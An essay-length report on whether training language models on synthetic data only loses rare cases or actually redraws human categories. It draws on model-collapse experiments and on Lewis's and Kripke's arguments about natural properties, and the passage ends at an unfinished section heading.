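# Distribution narrowing versus conceptual re-partitioning in models trained on synthetic data

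## What it means to lose rare cases and what it means to redraw a category

In pre-training, the long first stage of training a large language model, developers adjust the model to assign high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. Later stages train it to answer questions and work through problems. People wrote nearly all the text used to train early models, so whatever those models learned about categories, such as what counts as a bird, a tool or a promise, came from human usage. This is less true each year, as developers now use synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, at every stage. Training each generation of models on the output of earlier ones is called recursive training.

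Training on synthetic data could distort a model's use of human categories in two ways. The model might stop generating unusual members of a category while still classifying them as people do, which is narrowing. Or it might put some things in different categories than before, which is re-partitioning. Few studies of synthetic data separate the two, although only re-partitioning would bear on naturalness, the degree to which a category groups things that are really alike.

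### How model output becomes training data

Some synthetic text enters training sets by accident, through the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and corrected their counts for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year over the previous two years. It ranged from 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5% on the least linked. These are shares of pages rather than words, and a page counts in full even if a person wrote it and a model only polished it. Developers also filter a crawl before training on it, so the 24% figure does not estimate the synthetic share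 of any training set. Still, a developer who wants purely human web text now has to make an effort to get it.

Developers also generate text deliberately, on a much larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes about 10 trillion synthetic pre-training tokens; four of the six models share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on another family of open models, reports over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them from web text rephrased by a model. Because a rephrased page is based on a human one, its categories probably stay closer to human ones than those of freely generated text would. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further with SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 seed Wikipedia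 articles. Its developers first tried prompting one large model with rotating instructions, but this produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so they switched to choosing the type, style and difficulty of each query at random.

Developers use synthetic data because it can improve model performance. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports training small models on mixes that were 10% to 90% synthetic. Every mix beat the web-only baseline, which scored 13.8, and the best results (16.8) came at 60% to 80% synthetic. The paper also concludes that original web data remains essential for commonsense reasoning and linguistic variety.

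After pre-training, a model also learns from its own attempts. *K2-Horizon* describes reinforcement learning in which the model acts in an environment such as a code sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and the training update favours whatever succeeded. The model generates the text used for the update, so that text counts as synthetic data too, even though nobody compiles it into a corpus in the usual sense.

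### Cases and the rule that sorts them

Let x stand for a case, say a particular animal that a photograph or a description picks out, and c for the category the model puts it in. The model's behaviour is then a joint distribution over cases and categories, which splits into two factors:

p(x, c) = p(x) · p(c | x)

The factor p(x) is how often case x occurs, and p(c | x) is the probability that case x is assigned to category c. Narrowing changes p(x) by making rare cases rarer or removing them, but leaves p(c | x) unchanged. Re-partitioning changes p(c | x).

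A category's extension is everything the word applies to, including things nobody has encountered yet. A conditional probability is undefined for a case whose probability is zero, so p(c | x) has to mean the answer the model would give if presented with x, even if it would never produce x unprompted. The cases also have to be described without relying on the word being tested. If "penguin" simply meant "black-and-white bird" to the model, asking it whether penguins are birds would not test how it applies the word "bird".

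Statisticians have long made the same distinction for datasets. *Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) compares a trusted dataset with an untrusted one by splitting each joint distribution over features X and labels Y into P(X) and P(Y | X). A difference in P(X) is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and a difference in P(Y | X) is concept drift, where the same input gets a different label. Reweighting the examples can repair a covariate shift, but if the labels follow a different rule, reweighting by the inputs alone does not correct the problem. Reading narrowing as a kind of covariate shift and re-partitioning as a kind of concept drift is an inference, since Nodet and colleagues wrote about mislabelled and unrepresentative datasets, not models learning from other models.

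In an invented example, people apply "bird" to sparrows 60% of the time, robins 30%, penguins 9% and kiwis 1%. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is a standard measure of how diverse these uses are. It is zero if every use refers to the same animal, and it rises as the uses spread more evenly. Here it is 1.34 bits. Suppose two models have each moved away from this usage.

| | Human usage | Narrowed model | Re-partitioned model |
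|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Robin | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Penguin | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Kiwi | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Bat | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Entropy | 1.34 bits | 0.72 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Is a penguin a bird? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a bat a bird? | No | No | Yes |

The narrowed model has lost almost half its entropy but still labels a penguin "bird", so its category is unchanged. The re-partitioned model has a different category because it uses "bird" for whatever flies, even though its diversity has hardly changed.

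The percentages are misleading because they combine two factors. They are values of p(x | c), the mix of cases given the word "bird", which by Bayes's rule is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x). Suppose the original text mentions 60 sparrows, 30 robins, 9 penguins, 1 kiwi and 10 bats. The human rule picks out the first four kinds and gives 60/30/9/1. The rule "flies", applied to the same 110 mentions, gives 60/30/10, the last column of the table, without any change in how often each animal comes up.

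A fall in entropy isn't reliable evidence of narrowing either, because diversity statistics don't identify which factor changed. If the new rule were "small songbird", only 60 sparrows and 30 robins of the same 110 mentions would remain under "bird", with an entropy of 0.92 bits. An observer who looked only at diversity would report a loss of rare cases, when the model had actually stopped classifying penguins as birds.

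The ambiguity appears in real data. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time; in an older survey of American undergraduates, 31% gave oak first. This concentration of a tuned model's answers on a few typical ones is called mode collapse. For fruit, 14% of people gave "orange" first, against 3 of 828 model answers. For vegetables, 11% of people gave "tomato", against 0.2% of model answers. Parikh notes that a model may be right to leave out the tomato, since it is botanically a fruit, but that the orange has no such confound. The missing tomatoes could therefore reflect either narrowing or a redrawn category, while the missing oranges look like narrowing. Even this is an inference from common sense, because the census asked for examples and did not ask whether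 an orange is a fruit.

A small change in p(c | x) does not amount to a new category. People disagree about whether tomatoes are vegetables, and if a model's probability of calling a tomato a vegetable falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the boundary has barely moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 in its probability of calling a penguin a bird does redraw the category. The threshold between these cases is a judgement call. The definitions also leave open whether narrowing in one generation might cause re-partitioning in the next.

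### Changes that look like new categories

Suppose a model starts writing "oiseau" where it used to write "bird", and applies the new word to sparrows, robins, penguins and kiwis and to nothing else. This is relabelling, because the words have changed but the groups have not. In p(c | x), c should stand for the group. If it stood for the word the model produces, relabelling would cause a large change in p(c | x) and could be mistaken for re-partitioning. Formally, a change is only relabelling if some one-to-one dictionary from new words to old ones restores the original sorting for every case. Translating "oiseau" as "bird" does this. No such dictionary exists for a model that groups bats with sparrows and leaves penguins out, because its groups have different members.

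An image experiment in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference. It scrambled the pairing of pictures and names in two ways. One gave the pictures false names but kept the pictures within each category visually similar. The other removed that similarity, for example by putting pictures of kayaks, hummus and bandages under "bird". In this report's terms, which are not the study's, the first scramble resembles relabelling and the second is a redrawn group. The experimenters imposed both scrambles on the data, so neither is an example of a model drifting into such a change.

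Degeneration is a separate failure, in which output becomes too disordered to express any stable set of categories. *K2-Horizon* describes a case that arose during ordinary development. Extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, so the developers added a short corrective stage using preference pairs mined from the looping outputs. A model that repeats one phrase until it reaches its output limit has stopped sorting things into categories at all, so it has not redrawn a category such as "bird".

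Fluent nonsense is harder to spot than loops. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), language models wrote Italian descriptions for the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain other words. The descriptions drifted into English, French or Spanish in 6.35% of cases when the experimenters constrained the wording, and in 44.83% when they intervened on the model's internal representations. Other descriptions, such as one for *semolino* (semolina), were well-formed sentences with no link to the target. Sometimes the model described a neighbouring concept. For *falegname* (carpenter), for example, it described the activity instead of the person who does it.

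The study lists these as separate failure patterns, and they correspond fairly well to relabelling, degeneration and a possible change of category, although that mapping is again an inference. A single error, such as a slip from carpenter to carpentry, is weak evidence for any of the three. If a model describes semolina as something else, it may have attached the word to other things, or it may have produced noise. Repeated tests help distinguish the two. A re-partitioned model is following a rule, so it should make the same "mistake" again and extend it to similar cases, whereas a degenerate model gives scattered answers.

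### Where a model's categories show themselves

A model's sorting rule has to be inferred, though the discussion so far has treated it as directly observable. The evidence can come from the model's spontaneous use of words, its answers to questions about what belongs in a category, or its internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text. These sources can imply different rules, even in a model that nobody has retrained.

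*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how small open models use category words with how they answer questions about category membership. Gemma-2-2B rated "fruit" the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but answered No when asked whether it thought olives were fruit. Conversely, it answered that poodles are mammals but was comparatively unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76 across the whole test set, but at only 0.55 among pairs where the membership claim was true. A model's extension for "fruit" may therefore seem to differ depending on whether it is completing a sentence or answering a question.

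Part of the gap is innocent. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, use the noble gases: helium and oganesson are equally correct examples, yet nobody expects a model to offer them equally often. They write the probability of producing an answer y as

p_G(y) = Σ_v p(v) · π(y | v)

where v is a complete list of which answers are valid, p(v) is the model's credence in that list, and π(y | v) is the chance of picking y from among the valid ones. Oganesson can score low because the model doubts that it is a noble gas, or because π seldom picks it. This is the narrowing problem again in other notation, with v in the role of the sorting rule and π in that of the frequency of cases.

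They correct for this by also asking the model for a *wrong* answer, then subtracting the log probability of y under that prompt from its log probability under the ordinary one. A word that is merely rare will be rare under both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels. In the bird example, a narrowed model would seldom give "penguin" as an example of either a bird or a non-bird, while the model that means "flying thing" by "bird" should offer penguins fairly readily as non-birds. The cancellation is approximate. It assumes that a word's general frequency doesn't depend on whether it is a correct answer, and the authors concede that language models have no consistent set of beliefs behind their replies and are seldom trained to give wrong answers on request.

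Asking a model whether a particular case belongs to a category comes closest to measuring p(c | x) directly. Asking for a definition is a much weaker test. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to classify or produce instances of the concepts they had defined correctly. A re-partitioned model could presumably define "bird" correctly and still classify bats as birds.

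A model's internal representations can contain structure that its answers don't show. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) further pre-trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on data that included ordinary sentences describing an invented hierarchy of fictional entities. The more specific the category two entities shared, the more similar their internal representations became, and clustering the representations recovered the whole hierarchy. Because the experimenters knew the true taxonomy in advance, this is good evidence that a category can be reflected in a model's internal representations.

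But a model can represent a category internally without being able to report it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent numerals with a distortion at the points where a number gains a digit, but only two could identify the distinction when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap for facts in three models, where scoring answers from internal states uncovered 40% more knowledge on average than any score based on outputs. If training removed a category from a model's answers, the grouping might well survive in its internal states, and it isn't obvious whether to call that category lost or hidden.

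*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated conceptual structure with three techniques from cognitive psychology. The human estimates were consistent across methods, cultures and languages, while estimates from a single model varied much more with the task. The models tested were from early 2023, and the size of the effect may have changed since. Still, given the olive example, a difference between an old model's membership answers and a new model's word use is not enough evidence that a category has changed.

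The safer comparison puts the same questions to a model before and after training. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) makes this comparison, though the added training used images paired with text rather than synthetic data. The training made models better at a question-answering task that depends on knowing which things belong to which category. But when the experimenters asked directly whether a cat is an animal, and whether it is a vehicle, a fruit, a tool or a vegetable, the models' judgements were generally no different from those of the text-only models.

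## Why only redrawn categories would threaten human-relative naturalness

A before-and-after comparison covers a finite number of cases, and any finite set of answers fits more than one category. A model that correctly sorts every animal and vegetable on a test list could still sort the next one in a way that no person would. Philosophers have raised the same problem about human speakers, and one influential answer is that some categories are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, people mean the more natural one. If that is right, what matters for a model trained on synthetic data is whether it is still biased toward the categories that people prefer. Losing rare cases doesn't by itself change that bias.

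### Why past use does not settle what a word means

Saul Kripke illustrated the problem, which he drew from Wittgenstein, with an invented operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their sums so far are correct both as addition and as "quaddition", so their past answers can't show which of the two they meant by "plus". Written instructions don't help, because a reader could misinterpret them in the same way. Nelson Goodman had earlier invented a similar word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some date, say the end of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and the two words differ only for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

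More evidence of the same kind makes no difference. Let D be the record of how people have used a word, and let E be a candidate for its extension. By Bayes's rule,

p(E | D) ∝ p(D | E) · p(E)

where the prior, p(E), is how strongly a learner favours E before seeing the record. Green and grue fit the examined emeralds equally well, so p(D | E) is the same for both, and the ratio between their probabilities after a million emeralds is the same as it was before the first. Whatever favours green has to be in the prior.

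To learn a usable category, a learner must have an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. If n cases remain unexamined, 2ⁿ possible extensions of the category fit the examined cases, and any particular new case belongs to exactly half of them. A learner that gave all these extensions equal weight would therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to the new case being in the category, however many examples it had seen.

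In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) answered Kripke's puzzle by arguing that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, because instances of adding resemble one another in a way that instances of quadding do not. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction". A person could still mean quaddition, for example by announcing a plan to tease philosophers with it, but they would have to say or think something that fits badly with addition. Otherwise, addition is the default interpretation. Lewis treats grue in the same way. Interpreting people correctly involves presuming that they are biased towards believing that things are green rather than grue, because without some such presumption nothing would settle what they believe.

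In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis applied the idea to language as a whole. Hilary Putnam had argued, in Lewis's reconstruction, that if an interpretation of our words only has to make our theories true, then nearly any consistent theory is true, because some assignment of referents will always make it true if the world contains enough things. Lewis concluded that an interpretation must also favor eligible referents. Some things and classes are more eligible than others because their boundaries follow objective similarities and differences. He ranks the silver things above the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above the grue things, with all four far above the countless miscellaneous classes. The right interpretation best balances the eligibility of referents against the truth of theories. How to weigh the two is vague, so some indeterminacy remains,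 and Lewis concedes that undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

Putnam replied to proposals of this kind that a theory of eligible referents is just more theory, which can be reinterpreted like any other. Lewis answers that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make the sentences about the constraint true. A similar distinction should apply to language models. A model could reproduce everything people have written about which categories are natural and still sort new cases by some other standard.

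Some rival interpretations never affect anyone's answers. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, describes one in which the French "est blanche" applies to whatever a fixed permutation of the universe maps onto a white thing. The referents of names shift to compensate, so every sentence keeps its truth value. These rivals matter for the theory of reference but not for re-partitioning. Re-partitioning changes the answer to some possible question about which things belong in which category, so the relevant rivals are ones like grue, which also change such answers.

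Scholars disagree about how much of this theory of language Lewis held. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, maintains that the version in the 1984 paper was never Lewis's considered view, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats "meaning = use plus naturalness" as a heuristic rather than a theory. The point about synthetic data requires only that something besides past use ranks the candidates, which is much less than Lewis's full account.

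### Whether the ranking depends on people

Lewis means his ranking of properties to be independent of minds. The properties that fundamental physics discovers, such as mass and charge, rank highest, and other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in terms of those. Williams suggests a toy version that scores a property by the number of logical connectives in its shortest definition, with higher scores meaning less natural. If having positive charge and having a mass of 1 kg are both perfectly natural, having both scores 1. Lewis denies that people make properties natural by taking an interest in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* quote his later remark that a property is natural or unnatural "simpliciter, not relative to one or another world".

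Theodore Sider, another defender of this kind of view, also holds, according to Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, that it is better to think and speak in terms that carve the world at its joints. Dorr and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the weaker claim that some truths are more worth knowing than others. Finding out whether neutrinos have mass, for example, is worth more than memorising a telephone directory. But they doubt that anything of intrinsic value could depend on a thinker's system of representation.

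It is hard to see how a ranking based on physics would handle everyday words. Williams says he has no real idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like, though the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes report that Sider is optimistic that finite definitions exist. Surfaces that look green to people, for example, can differ greatly in physical make-up, so a physical definition of green would presumably be long and messy, yet people pick out green things at a glance. A ranking based on physics would probably put green in quite a different place from one based on human perception.

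Williams also considers a ranking that keeps Lewis's method of comparing the lengths of definitions but replaces the vocabulary of fundamental physics with English, or with the combined vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology. Williams calls this kind of ranking "parochial" and defends it as a fallback that lets reference work even if there are no natural properties of the kind Lewis needs. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* has the related aim of rebuilding Lewis's accounts of reference and other matters without perfectly natural properties.

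The simplest parochial ranking, based on the words that English happens to contain, can misinterpret another community's words. Williams imagines a community that uses the colour word "G" much as English speakers use "green", but favours bluer shades and refuses to apply it to some yellowish ones. "G" plainly means something slightly different from "green". But English has a short word for green and no short description of G, so the ranking would push the interpretation of "G" towards green, against the community's own usage. Williams also accepts that the ranking makes grue as strong a candidate as green, since Goodman added "grue" to English. His remedies are to add terms for every similar property wherever English draws an arbitrary line, and to leave troublesome artificial predicates off the list of words.

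The remedies suggest that vocabulary is a poor basis for the ranking. Human-relative naturalness, in the sense that matters for language models, depends more broadly on which differences people can perceive, which similarities strike them, and what they do with the things they sort. Green ranks well above grue by this standard, although English has a word for each.

Lewis objects that it is circular to define natural properties as the ones that feature in human thought, because no one can work out what people are thinking about without already treating some properties as more natural than others. The human-relative account can avoid this circle, at least in part, by starting from facts that don't require interpreting anyone's thoughts. For example, experimenters can measure which colour samples people can tell apart, and which new samples they pick after seeing a few examples, without deciding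 what "green" means. It is an open question whether such facts are enough to fix a complete ranking of properties by naturalness.

The two accounts may not compete directly. Dorr and Hawthorne list eleven roles that Lewis gives to naturalness, and suggest asking how many of them a single ranking of properties could fill, instead of whether natural properties exist. On their list, natural properties make things similar, are easy to refer to, determine every other fact about the world, and are identified by empirical methods, chiefly physics. A human-relative ranking looks well suited to the first two roles and unable to fill the others. Someone could therefore accept it for explaining what words mean and rely on physics to describe what the world is fundamentally like.

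A human ranking will also vary with context. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that judgements of similarity do, since two people might count as alike when the subject is appearance but not when it is personality. A model that shared the human ranking would have to share these shifts too.

### The argument from unseen cases

If naturalness is human-relative, it is possible to say fairly exactly what training on synthetic data could damage.

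1. Any finite record of how people use a word fits many extensions, which agree on the recorded cases and differ on others.
2. The extension that a speaker or a model goes by therefore depends on a ranking of the candidates as well as on the record.
3. On the human-relative account, human perception, cognition and practice supply the ranking that settles what people mean.
4. A model trained on human text may acquire a ranking close enough to the human one that it extends words to new cases as people do.
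5. Narrowing leaves the ranking and the sorting rule as they were, so the model still sorts a missing case, or an entirely new one, as people would.
6. If re-partitioning comes about through a changed ranking, the model and people can agree on every case in the record and still disagree about new ones.
7. So of these two changes, only re-partitioning could undo the inheritance described in step 4.

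Suppose the human text in a training set applies the word "green" to grass, emeralds, limes and, very occasionally, the pale grey-green glaze called celadon. A narrowed model's output never mentions celadon, but the model still labels a celadon bowl "green" when given a photograph of it and asked for its colour. Now suppose another model has come to use "green" as Williams's community uses "G". It applies the word to grass, emeralds, limes and celadon, as people do, because none of these is near the disputed edges. If a manufacturer then brings out a paint on the blue side of the human boundary, people will call it blue and this model will label it green, a difference that nothing in the model's earlier output would have revealed.

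The idea at risk is that a model learns human standards from human text and keeps them. The model's behaviour doesn't change what people find natural, at least until people start copying it.

Step 4 is an empirical claim, and whether models have human-like categories at all needs separate evidence. The ranking in step 2 also can't be a learner's entire inductive bias. Dorr and Hawthorne mention a probability function that treats every coin toss as fair and independent. It looks quite natural, but a learner who started from it would keep expecting heads half the time, however often the coin landed heads. A model could therefore share the human ranking of categories and still learn badly from evidence.

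Step 5 is true largely by definition, so it can't show that any loss of rare cases observed in a real model is harmless in this way.

Another complication in step 6 is that a model's ranking might change without moving the boundary of any word it already uses, because the record for a common word like "green" can be rich enough to outweigh a slightly odd ranking. The change would then appear when the model learned a new word from a few examples and extended it in a way people would not. To cover this case, the argument must count differences in the categories a model would form for new words as re-partitioning, along with changes in its existing ones.

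### Whether the lost cases held the category in place

One worry about step 5 is that rare cases do a lot to define a category. Occasional mentions of celadon as a green show that the category includes more than vivid shades. If synthetic text omits celadon, a model trained on that text has less evidence against the narrower category.

Even the original human text did not rule out every rival category. Suppose there are 20 shades, and human text makes clear whether "green" applies to 12 of them. There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort the other eight, and only one is the human way. If synthetic text leaves out three of the 12, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort the shades that are left unsettled. In both cases, a learner that settles on the human category does so because it prefers that category to the alternatives. Narrowing makes the learner depend more on this preference, but a learner trained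 on human text already depends on it heavily.

This reply protects some categories better than others. If the human category ranks above all the rivals that the lost cases used to exclude, a learner with the human ranking will still choose it. But some human categories aren't the default, and speakers have to give positive evidence for them, just as someone who means quaddition has to do something to show it. In Williams's community, "G" differs from "green" only because speakers apply it to certain bluish shades and withhold it from certain yellowish ones. If those borderline uses disappeared from the text, a learner who found green the more natural category would take "G" to mean green. The loss of rare cases would then have caused re-partitioning without any change in the ranking. Missing cases can also move a learned boundary for statistical reasons.

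Losing rare cases through narrowing threatens the inherited categories only if it leads some later model to sort cases differently. The argument doesn't rule this out over several generations of recursive training, and the risk should be greatest for categories that depend on unusual or borderline examples.

### Whether a model that sorts differently is simply wrong

Someone who accepts Lewis's mind-independent ranking can attribute a model's apparent re-partitioning to false beliefs instead of changed meanings. Suppose a model starts applying the word "silver" to polished tin. Silver things form a highly natural class, more natural than the class of things that are either silver or polished tin. On Lewis's account, the word may well still refer to silver, in which case its meaning hasn't changed and the model has a false belief about tin.

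The history of science gives this some support. Before relativity, people believed that whether two events were simultaneous didn't depend on the observer. Williams argues it is more plausible that they held false beliefs about simultaneity than that they spoke truly about some other, gerrymandered relation. Similarly, past speakers didn't distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass, but if rest mass is the more important of the two, they were probably referring to it.

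This works for silver and mass because one candidate is much more natural than its neighbours, but it works far less well for green. Green is less natural than silver and metal by Lewis's standard, and a version of green shifted slightly towards blue is presumably about as natural as the original. If so, naturalness would not favour the human meaning over the shifted one. Even a follower of Lewis should then accept that a model which consistently uses "green" for the shifted category means something different by it. Many everyday categories are probably more like green than silver in this respect.

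Persistence also matters, because Lewis's account balances naturalness against fit with what a speaker says and does. A few misapplications of "silver" to tin count as mistakes. But if the model consistently called tin "silver", extended the word to other shiny white metals, and corrected people who objected, the ordinary meaning would fit its usage less and less until, at no exact point, the less natural interpretation became the better one.

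A user who relies on the model is misinformed about the tin in either case, but the two descriptions differ about which standard the model has departed from. If naturalness is mind-independent, a model could depart from human categories by moving closer to the real divisions in nature, as physicists did when they separated the two kinds of mass. Re-partitioning would then be progress by Lewis's standard but still a departure from the human ranking, so the argument is specifically about human-relative naturalness.

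### Categories that people do not share

Human categories also vary. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, where English has one. Williams asks why a parochial ranking should start from English rather than French or Swahili, and notes that whether "spork" gets special treatment depends on whether one starts from the English of 1900 or of 2000. He answers that the choice has no deep significance. Different starting points may yield slightly different notions of reference, and he sees no harm in having several.

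If so, a model that shifts from one human way of sorting to another hasn't lost human-relative naturalness. The model that uses "green" as others use "G" has re-partitioned the colours by the standards of English. But Williams presents "G" as a word that a community of people might use, and anyone who saw a few dozen labelled paint samples could probably learn to label new ones correctly. The shift could still cause misunderstandings, since the model would be using a familiar word in an unfamiliar way, but it would not show that the model sorts by standards alien to people.

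It would be different if the model's category resembled grue. People can understand grue, and Lewis refers to it in order to discuss it, so a category isn't human just because people can state its rule. People arrive at green, by contrast, without being told the rule. Given a handful of green things, they go on to pick out other green things, and nobody goes on to grue ones. A model's new category would therefore threaten human-relative naturalness only if people, whatever language they speak, would not arrive at it from the same examples. This standard is vague in borderline cases because training and culture affect which categories people learn easily. A radiologist's categories, for example, take years of practice to acquire and may look arbitrary to a layperson.

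Re-partitioning is therefore necessary but not sufficient to threaten human-relative naturalness. Narrowing, relabelling and degeneration don't replace a human category with a rival one, and people may readily adopt a redrawn boundary or already use it elsewhere. An experiment that found only a shifted boundary wouldn't show whether the new category is unnatural to people. To find out, researchers would need to give people the model's own examples and check whether they sort new cases as the model does.

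## The view that rare cases are lost and categories survive

A conservative view is that training on synthetic data mostly doesn't cause the re-partitioning that could threaten human categories. On this view, models stop mentioning penguins and kiwis but still classify animals as people do. The view has strong support. Elementary statistics predicts that rare cases will disappear, and experiments on models trained on their own output have broadly confirmed this.

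The evidence comes from two bodies of research, one on model collapse and the other on mode collapse. Model collapse is the degradation of models over generations of recursive training, and the cases that disappear can be lost permanently. Mode collapse happens within a single tuned model, as in the models that nearly always named the oak, and users can often still get the missing answers by asking differently.

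### How sampling loses rare cases

Suppose a model copies its training data perfectly, in the sense that it generates each word exactly as often as the word occurred. If a word occurs k times in a dataset of n draws, the model produces it with probability k/n, and the chance that n new draws all miss it is

(1 − k/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵏ

A word that occurred once has a 37% chance of being missing from the new draws, and a word that occurred five times has a 0.7% chance. The next model is trained only on those draws, so it assigns a missing word a probability of zero, and the word cannot reappear in any later generation.

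Words that survive one generation can still disappear later, because their counts fluctuate. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving t generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/t), so its expected lifetime grows roughly in proportion to its original count. They also showed that, in a variant where the size of each dataset varies slightly, the probability that the word has disappeared by generation t is exactly e^(−λ·g(t)), where g(1) = 1 and g(t+1) = 1 − e^(−g(t)).

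| Occurrences in the original data | Lost by generation 1 | Lost by generation 10 | Lost by generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% | 91% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 3% | 68% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 14% |

These simple models lose reasonably common words slowly, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time if the samples are large. Their result assumes that each generation fits its data almost optimally and that only the first trains on human data.

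If the process runs long enough, only one item remains. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. In the invented example of "bird", recursive resampling of human usage would end with only sparrows 60% of the time and only kiwis 1% of the time.

Quantities that vary continuously lose their spread in a similar way. If each generation fits a normal distribution to n samples from the last one, and estimates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by n, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) per generation. With n = 100, it halves after about 69 generations. Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead, which keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. A typical run still loses half its variance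 in about 69 generations, while a few runs with unusually large variances keep the average constant, and the variance in every run eventually goes to zero. Suresh and colleagues prove that after t generations the chance that the standard deviation still exceeds ε is at most (σ₀/ε)·e^(−t/(4n−1)), where σ₀ is its starting value. With 100 samples per generation, this guarantees at least a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of its starting value by about 2,100 generations, though it may well do so sooner.

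Losing rare cases through resampling doesn't change how cases are categorized. Suppose each draw is an animal paired with its label. Resampling can lose every penguin labeled "bird", but it can't produce a penguin labeled "not a bird" unless that pair was already in the data. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to expect narrowing without re-partitioning, although it is inferred from sampling models that don't include labels. The argument applies to cases that people label consistently. For a disputed case such as the tomato, resampling also changes the proportions of the labels, and one label may eventually replace the others.

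The argument also assumes that a model copies its data, but neural networks generalise from it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore add two sources of error to the sampling error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best fit. For example, a model that can only represent one bell curve will, if trained on data with two separate clusters, put probability in the gap between them, where there was no data. Such in-between samples are one reason to suspect that losing rare cases could itself move a boundary.

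### Narrowing and strange output in OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues looked for these effects in OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then had it continue each 64-token passage in the collection with another 64 tokens. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They repeated the process with each new model, and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

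The main measure was perplexity on the original test articles. This is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations were trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. The paper doesn't explain why this starting value is 20 when the earlier score was 34, so the implied 40% increase is only a rough guide. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

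The researchers also used the first model to measure how probable later models' text was. Most of the text became more probable, as one would expect if models were losing unusual material. But later models also produced a long tail of very improbable text, including sequences that the researchers conclude the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Perpendicular Revival architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was about populations of "black-tailed", "white-tailed", "blue-tailed", "red-tailed" and "yellow-" jackrabbits.

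The later model produced blue-tailed jackrabbits, which do not exist, alongside the real black-tailed and white-tailed ones. It was probably repeating a phrase and changing the colour, which would be degeneration rather than a change in how it categorises rabbits. Read literally, though, the output extends a human category, and a model that had only lost rare cases would not invent new ones. The published experiment can't settle this, because it didn't test which animals the ninth model would call jackrabbits. The researchers did check whether repetition alone caused the collapse, by penalising repeated phrases during generation. This made the collapse worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

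Part of the narrowing may also come from the use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it favours typical text even before any retraining.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage of model collapse, in which the model loses information about the tails of the distribution, from a late stage, in which it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variance. The early stage fits the conservative view well. The late stage is harder to classify, because a distribution could stop resembling the original through narrowing, re-partitioning or disorder. A 2023 version of the paper defined the late stage as one in which the model "entangles different modes of the original distributions", which could amount to merging two categories if the modes were, for example,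 birds and bats. The 2024 definition no longer mentions entanglement.

### What changes when the human data stay

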